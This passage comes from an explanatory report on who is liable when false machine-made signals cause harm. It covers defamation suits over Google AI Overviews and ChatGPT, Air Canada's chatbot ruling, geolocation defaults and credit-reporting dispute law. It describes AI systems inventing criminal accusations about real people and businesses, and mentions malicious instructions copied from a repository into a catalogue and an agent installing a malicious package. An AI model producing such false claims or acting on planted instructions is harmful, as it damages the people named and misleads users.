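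Wolf River's evidence of lost business is unusually specific, but it covers only a small part of the losses the company claims. Wolf River listed about $388,000 in cancelled contracts, including a $150,000 contract that one customer cancelled in March 2025 and projects worth about $174,000 that a non-profit dropped. In its letter to Google, the company claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024 alone, and by June 2025 it estimated damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The listed contracts are less than 2% of the $24.7 million. Customers who read a false statement and never call leave no record, so the true loss could be much larger than $388,000, but Wolf River will have to estimate it.

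Google's public defence is that mistakes happen with any new technology and that it "acted quickly to fix it". However, PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still returned the claim that the company faced a state lawsuit. Google displayed a disclaimer, but users had to click "Show more" to see it.

The latest ruling is procedural and doesn't address whether Google is liable. Google had moved the case to federal court, and on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed the deadline. Google had 30 days to request the move once it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake. It learned this from Wolf River's letter in March 2025 but waited until June.

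### Other cases about AI answers

OpenAI won the best-known American AI defamation case to be decided on the evidence. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that in 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl received an answer from ChatGPT stating that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Riehl had not believed the answer, OpenAI had shown him warnings, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this answer would probably be false.

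Wolf River's case is stronger because its customers believed the answer and acted on it, and because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure. American law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private plaintiffs generally need to prove only negligence.

On 24 July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, even though Starbuck accepts for now that he is a public figure. Starbuck lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made about him from August to October 2025, including invented criminal convictions. He says he sent Google's legal department two written notices before the first of these statements. If the notices described the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, that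 could be evidence of actual malice.

The ruling gives Starbuck only limited support, because Delaware lets a case proceed if success is merely possible. His evidence that other people received the statements includes a figure of 2,843,917 users, which came from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck can't claim the AI routinely makes false statements and then rely on its output. Adams replied that the figure might be true and left the question for later. The court opinion repeats the figure, but the number may well be another fabrication, because a chatbot normally can't see usage records.

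In Illinois, James Keene is suing Google over Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Keene was an FBI informant in prison against a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence, so this too looks like entity conflation. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued for more than a year after he first complained. Google argues that its Overviews are starting points for research and carry a warning about mistakes, but the judge found that the parties disagreed about whether the warning had appeared.

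A German court has gone furthest in holding a company responsible for its AI's answers. Two Munich publishers sued Google after an AI Overview linked them to subscription traps and other dubious practices, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. On 28 May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), held that an AI Overview is Google's own content, so Google can't use the protection that EU law gives to hosts and search engines for other people's material. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, one reason was that the system presented the results in its own words and structure, and began with a "Yes". Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

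| Case | Did readers believe the answer? | Did the company know of the problem? | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | The only known reader did not | No evidence that it did | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | Customers cancelled contracts | Yes, at least from March 2025 | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | One person reportedly did | Starbuck says he sent notices | Dismissal refused in July 2026 |
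| Keene v. Google | Not yet established | Keene says he complained from May 2025 | Part of the case continues |
| Munich publishers v. Google | They did not need to prove it | Yes, they sent a formal warning | Order against Google in May 2026, not final in June |

The German and American results are closer than they look because the plaintiffs asked for different things. The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding that anyone was careless, while the American plaintiffs want money and so have to prove fault. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes an "emerging debate" in Germany that includes a Berlin decision from days after the Munich one. By October, Forrester had counted two German courts that treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

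### Section 230 and generated text

The main American protection for websites is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996 and still in force. Under it, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". A provider of information is anyone responsible for creating or developing it, even in part. If a user posts a lie on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum.

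Courts have applied this protection to automated editing. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google search result seemed to connect him with a child-abuse case. The excerpt had joined the end of one court case to the name of the next, which was his. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because the words came from someone else's page and Google had only shortened them.

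Google could argue that an AI Overview is a more elaborate excerpt, built from other people's pages in response to the user's own words, but its model created the sentence saying that Minnesota was suing Wolf River. Nobody else had written that, so Google is at least partly responsible for developing it. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion that includes the law professor Eugene Volokh, takes the view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so that ruling leaves the question open. An answer that accurately repeats a false web page would be a harder case than Wolf River's, because the falsehood would come from another provider.

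### What each party could know and prevent

When a false signal passes through several parties, each can usually blame another, as Tribune and Google did in 2008. Comparing what each party could have known is more useful than looking for a single cause.

| Party | What it could know | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the signal | Whether it is a measurement, a guess or a fake | The original error |
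| Registry or index | Who published an entry and when it first appeared | Repeating it without an owner, date or warning |
| Summariser | Which pages it read and whether they support its sentence | Claims that no page supports |
| Agent developer | Which signals the agent relies on | Risky actions based on one unchecked signal |
| Deployer | Its own policies and the agent's permissions | Wrong answers about its own business |
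| User | What they asked for | Little, unless the agent shows its evidence |

The economist and judge Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This often favours placing the duty to check near the start of the chain. If checking a tool takes an hour and a thousand people would otherwise each check it, one check by the catalogue saves 999 hours. But a company near the start may not know how others will use its data.

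### Authors of false signals

The American company MaxMind sells a database that estimates where internet connections are located. For some connections, it knew only that they were somewhere in the United States. It gave these a default location near the middle of the country, rounded to 38° north, 97° west, which was on a farm near Potwin, Kansas. By 2016, when the journalist Kashmir Hill traced the problem, the database had assigned more than 600 million internet addresses to that location.

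Police, federal agents and angry victims of online fraud had been turning up at the farm for years, looking for criminals, stolen goods and missing people. Someone left a broken toilet in the driveway. The tenants sued MaxMind in August 2016.

MaxMind said it had advertised the database as accurate to a town or postcode, never to a household. Its customers should have known this, and an investigator should have confirmed the address before visiting. But only MaxMind knew which coordinates were defaults. The precise coordinates hid that uncertainty, much as the specific date Google gave the undated United article did. After Hill contacted the company, it moved the default to a lake. Replacing the coordinates with "United States, exact location unknown" would have been better still, because software designed to display a house would have had no point to put on a map.

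MaxMind made an honest mistake, so a victim would usually have to prove negligence. Anyone who deliberately fakes a signal can be held liable under fraud or computer-crime laws, but those laws are of little use against an anonymous attacker abroad.

The US Federal Trade Commission also has a rule against fake reviews, in force since 21 October 2024. It bans selling or buying fake "indicators of social media influence", such as followers, views and likes, if the seller or buyer knew or should have known that they were fake and the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. Merchants who sell GitHub stars seem clearly covered if GitHub counts as social media. Inflated npm downloads fit the wording less well, because a package registry isn't a social network. Only the government can enforce the rule, so a developer who loses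 users to a rival with purchased stars can't sue under it.

### Registries and indexes

In the United States, Section 230 generally protects a catalogue that displays someone else's description, even if the description contains malicious instructions like those Glama copied from a FakeGit repository. The protection is weaker for a score the catalogue calculates itself, because the score is the catalogue's own content. But a score of 7 out of 10 is usually an opinion, which is hard to prove false. A label such as "scanned for malware" is a factual claim, and a catalogue that never ran the scan could be liable for deceiving people.

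The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It became law in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

The Act mostly exempts open-source developers. Someone who publishes a free package without a commercial purpose has no duties under it, and merely hosting packages on a registry doesn't count as putting them on the market. Foundations and companies that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use are "stewards", which must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities but don't face fines. Most of the responsibility falls on manufacturers that build free packages into commercial products. They must take due care when choosing a package and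 report any vulnerability they find to its maintainer.

This division is sensible, since a volunteer can't investigate every use of a free library. It also gives manufacturers a reason to look beyond download counts and stars. But a person who asks a coding agent to write a program for private use isn't a manufacturer, so perhaps nobody in that chain has a duty under the Act to check the packages.

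### Summarisers and agent developers

The company that runs a summariser could have prevented the Wolf River error most directly. It had the four pages and the sentence, so it could have checked whether any page named Wolf River as a defendant. A publisher that supplied an accurate article had no chance to do this. Responsibility is harder to assign when several summarisers form a chain. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued both Microsoft and an Indian news outlet over an article that falsely said he was on trial for sexual misconduct. According to PPC Land, the outlet produced the article with an AI chatbot, and Microsoft's MSN portal then carried it.

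For agent developers, the most important change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

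Suppose an agent installs a malicious package that deletes a family's photos. The directive covers the destruction of personal data, so the family could claim against the agent's manufacturer if a reasonably safe agent would have avoided the package. A software company that lost its source code the same way couldn't claim, because the directive protects only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses and damage to reputation. Most victims in the cases so far, such as shareholders, developers and Wolf River, would get no compensation under it.

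The directive also distinguishes software from information. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader was injured. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this principle, so a false catalogue entry is probably not a product, although an agent that acts on it is. A summariser is harder to classify because it is software, but the information in its answer is what harms the user.

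### Deployers and users

The law is much clearer when a company uses an AI system to deal with its own customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But it linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

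Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer named Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument a "remarkable submission". In February 2024, it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

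The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. Air Canada knew its fare policy, chose to use the chatbot and could have tested it on common questions. A deployer whose agent recommends a package or a supplier knows much less about them than Air Canada knew about its fares. But the deployer still controls what the agent may do, so it can require a person's approval before the agent spends money or installs software.

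Users are the last to see the signal and usually know the least about it. Moffatt could have opened the link, and anyone who looked up Wolf River could have read the attorney general's announcement. But a law that held users responsible for failing to check would remove most of the reason to use a summary. The case for holding users responsible is stronger when they have a professional duty to check. A police officer who searches a house because of one line in a database is also a user of metadata, and the people inside had no say in how the officer used it.

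### How credit reporting corrects errors

Credit reporting has dealt with a similar chain for decades. Banks and other suppliers, called furnishers, send records of people's debts to credit agencies, which combine them into reports and scores. Lenders then decide from these without examining the original accounts. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970 and still in force, gives duties to each of them. Agencies have to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Furnishers may not report information that they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is wrong. The Act also sets out how to correct a mistake:

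1. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell them and name the agency that supplied it.
2. The person can see their file for free and dispute an entry.
3. The agency has five business days to notify the furnisher and usually 30 days to finish investigating.
4. The furnisher has to investigate too. If the entry is wrong, it has to tell every national agency that received it.
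5. The agency has to correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. If the dispute continues, the person can add a short statement to the file.

The fourth step is the most relevant to trust cascades because the correction must follow the same routes as the error. Software developers have no such right when antivirus vendors copy a false detection.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act has had mixed results. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help, and 262 of them (26%) found a possible error that could affect their credit. After they filed disputes, 206 had at least one report changed, though a change doesn't prove there was an error, since agencies also have to delete entries that nobody verifies. For 5.2% of all participants, the change raised their score enough that lenders might have offered better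 terms. Forty years after the Act was passed, these people had been at risk of paying more because of information that was corrected or deleted once they disputed it.

Many disputes also ended without agreement. In 2015 the Commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour, and 84 still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

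One reason may be that the dispute process is itself a chain of summaries. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US regulator, found in 2012 that agencies passed about 85% of disputed items to furnishers. The agencies reduced each person's explanation to a short code, often without forwarding the supporting documents. The furnisher then compared the code with its own records, which might contain the original error, so the check was not independent.

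Enforcement also matters. The Bureau reported that the three national agencies gave relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined for 2021, down from almost 25% in 2019. The agencies blamed a large number of complaints from credit-repair firms, which charge people to dispute entries, including accurate ones. That probably explains part of the fall, but people with real errors were using the same complaint process.

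The Act has not prevented entity conflation either. TransUnion, one of the three agencies, sold a service that flagged people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by comparing only first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer saw that he had been flagged and refused to sell it to him. He led a lawsuit for 8,185 people flagged in the same way. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could seek damages for the false labels in federal court, because the others had not yet suffered concrete harm.

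### Extending these duties to machine-made metadata

The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects people, so it wouldn't help Wolf River or the developer of a software package. Businesses have had to rely on defamation law instead. In 1976 the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five customers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, was bankrupt. A 17-year-old employee had mistaken a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy for the company's. The Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award nine years later, in 1985. A duty to investigate within 30 days is much more useful to a small company than a years-long lawsuit.

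A duty to notify would help even more, because the subject of a bad signal often never learns about it. An agent that rejects a package because of a scanner's verdict doesn't inform the developer. If catalogues had to show developers the signals they publish about each package and the source of each signal, honest developers could find errors before losing many users.

The strongest objection is that attackers would use the same dispute rights. A malware author could dispute every accurate warning, and a rule that deletes whatever nobody verifies within 30 days would reward whoever sent the most disputes. Credit agencies already have this problem, and a missing malware warning can do more damage than a missing record of a late payment. A safer rule for security warnings would keep the verdict, mark it as disputed and attach the scanner's evidence while someone investigates.

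Scale is another difficulty. In 2012 the American credit agencies dealt with about 10,000 furnishers, all of them identifiable organisations. But anyone can publish a web page or a package, and many catalogues are small or run by volunteers. Full duties would make sense only for large services whose signals other systems use automatically, such as major search engines, scanners and registries.

A duty to keep metadata accurate best suits facts that someone can check, such as a publication date, a named lawsuit or a download count. A search ranking is partly a judgement, and American courts have treated rankings as protected speech. For scores and rankings, a more realistic duty would be to disclose the inputs, so that a developer could at least correct any that were wrong.

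Credit law never had to deal with false claims that a system can rewrite for each search. A credit agency can delete a false entry from a file, but an AI Overview may have no stored entry to delete. If Wolf River had been able to file a dispute on the day it found the error, a 30-day deadline would have expired in early October 2024. Google could have met that deadline by blocking one answer and still shown the same false claim in response to a slightly different search. In the Munich case, a similar answer appeared after the publishers had sent their formal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. A useful duty would have to cover the claim however the system words it, and require the company to keep testing related searches after the correction.
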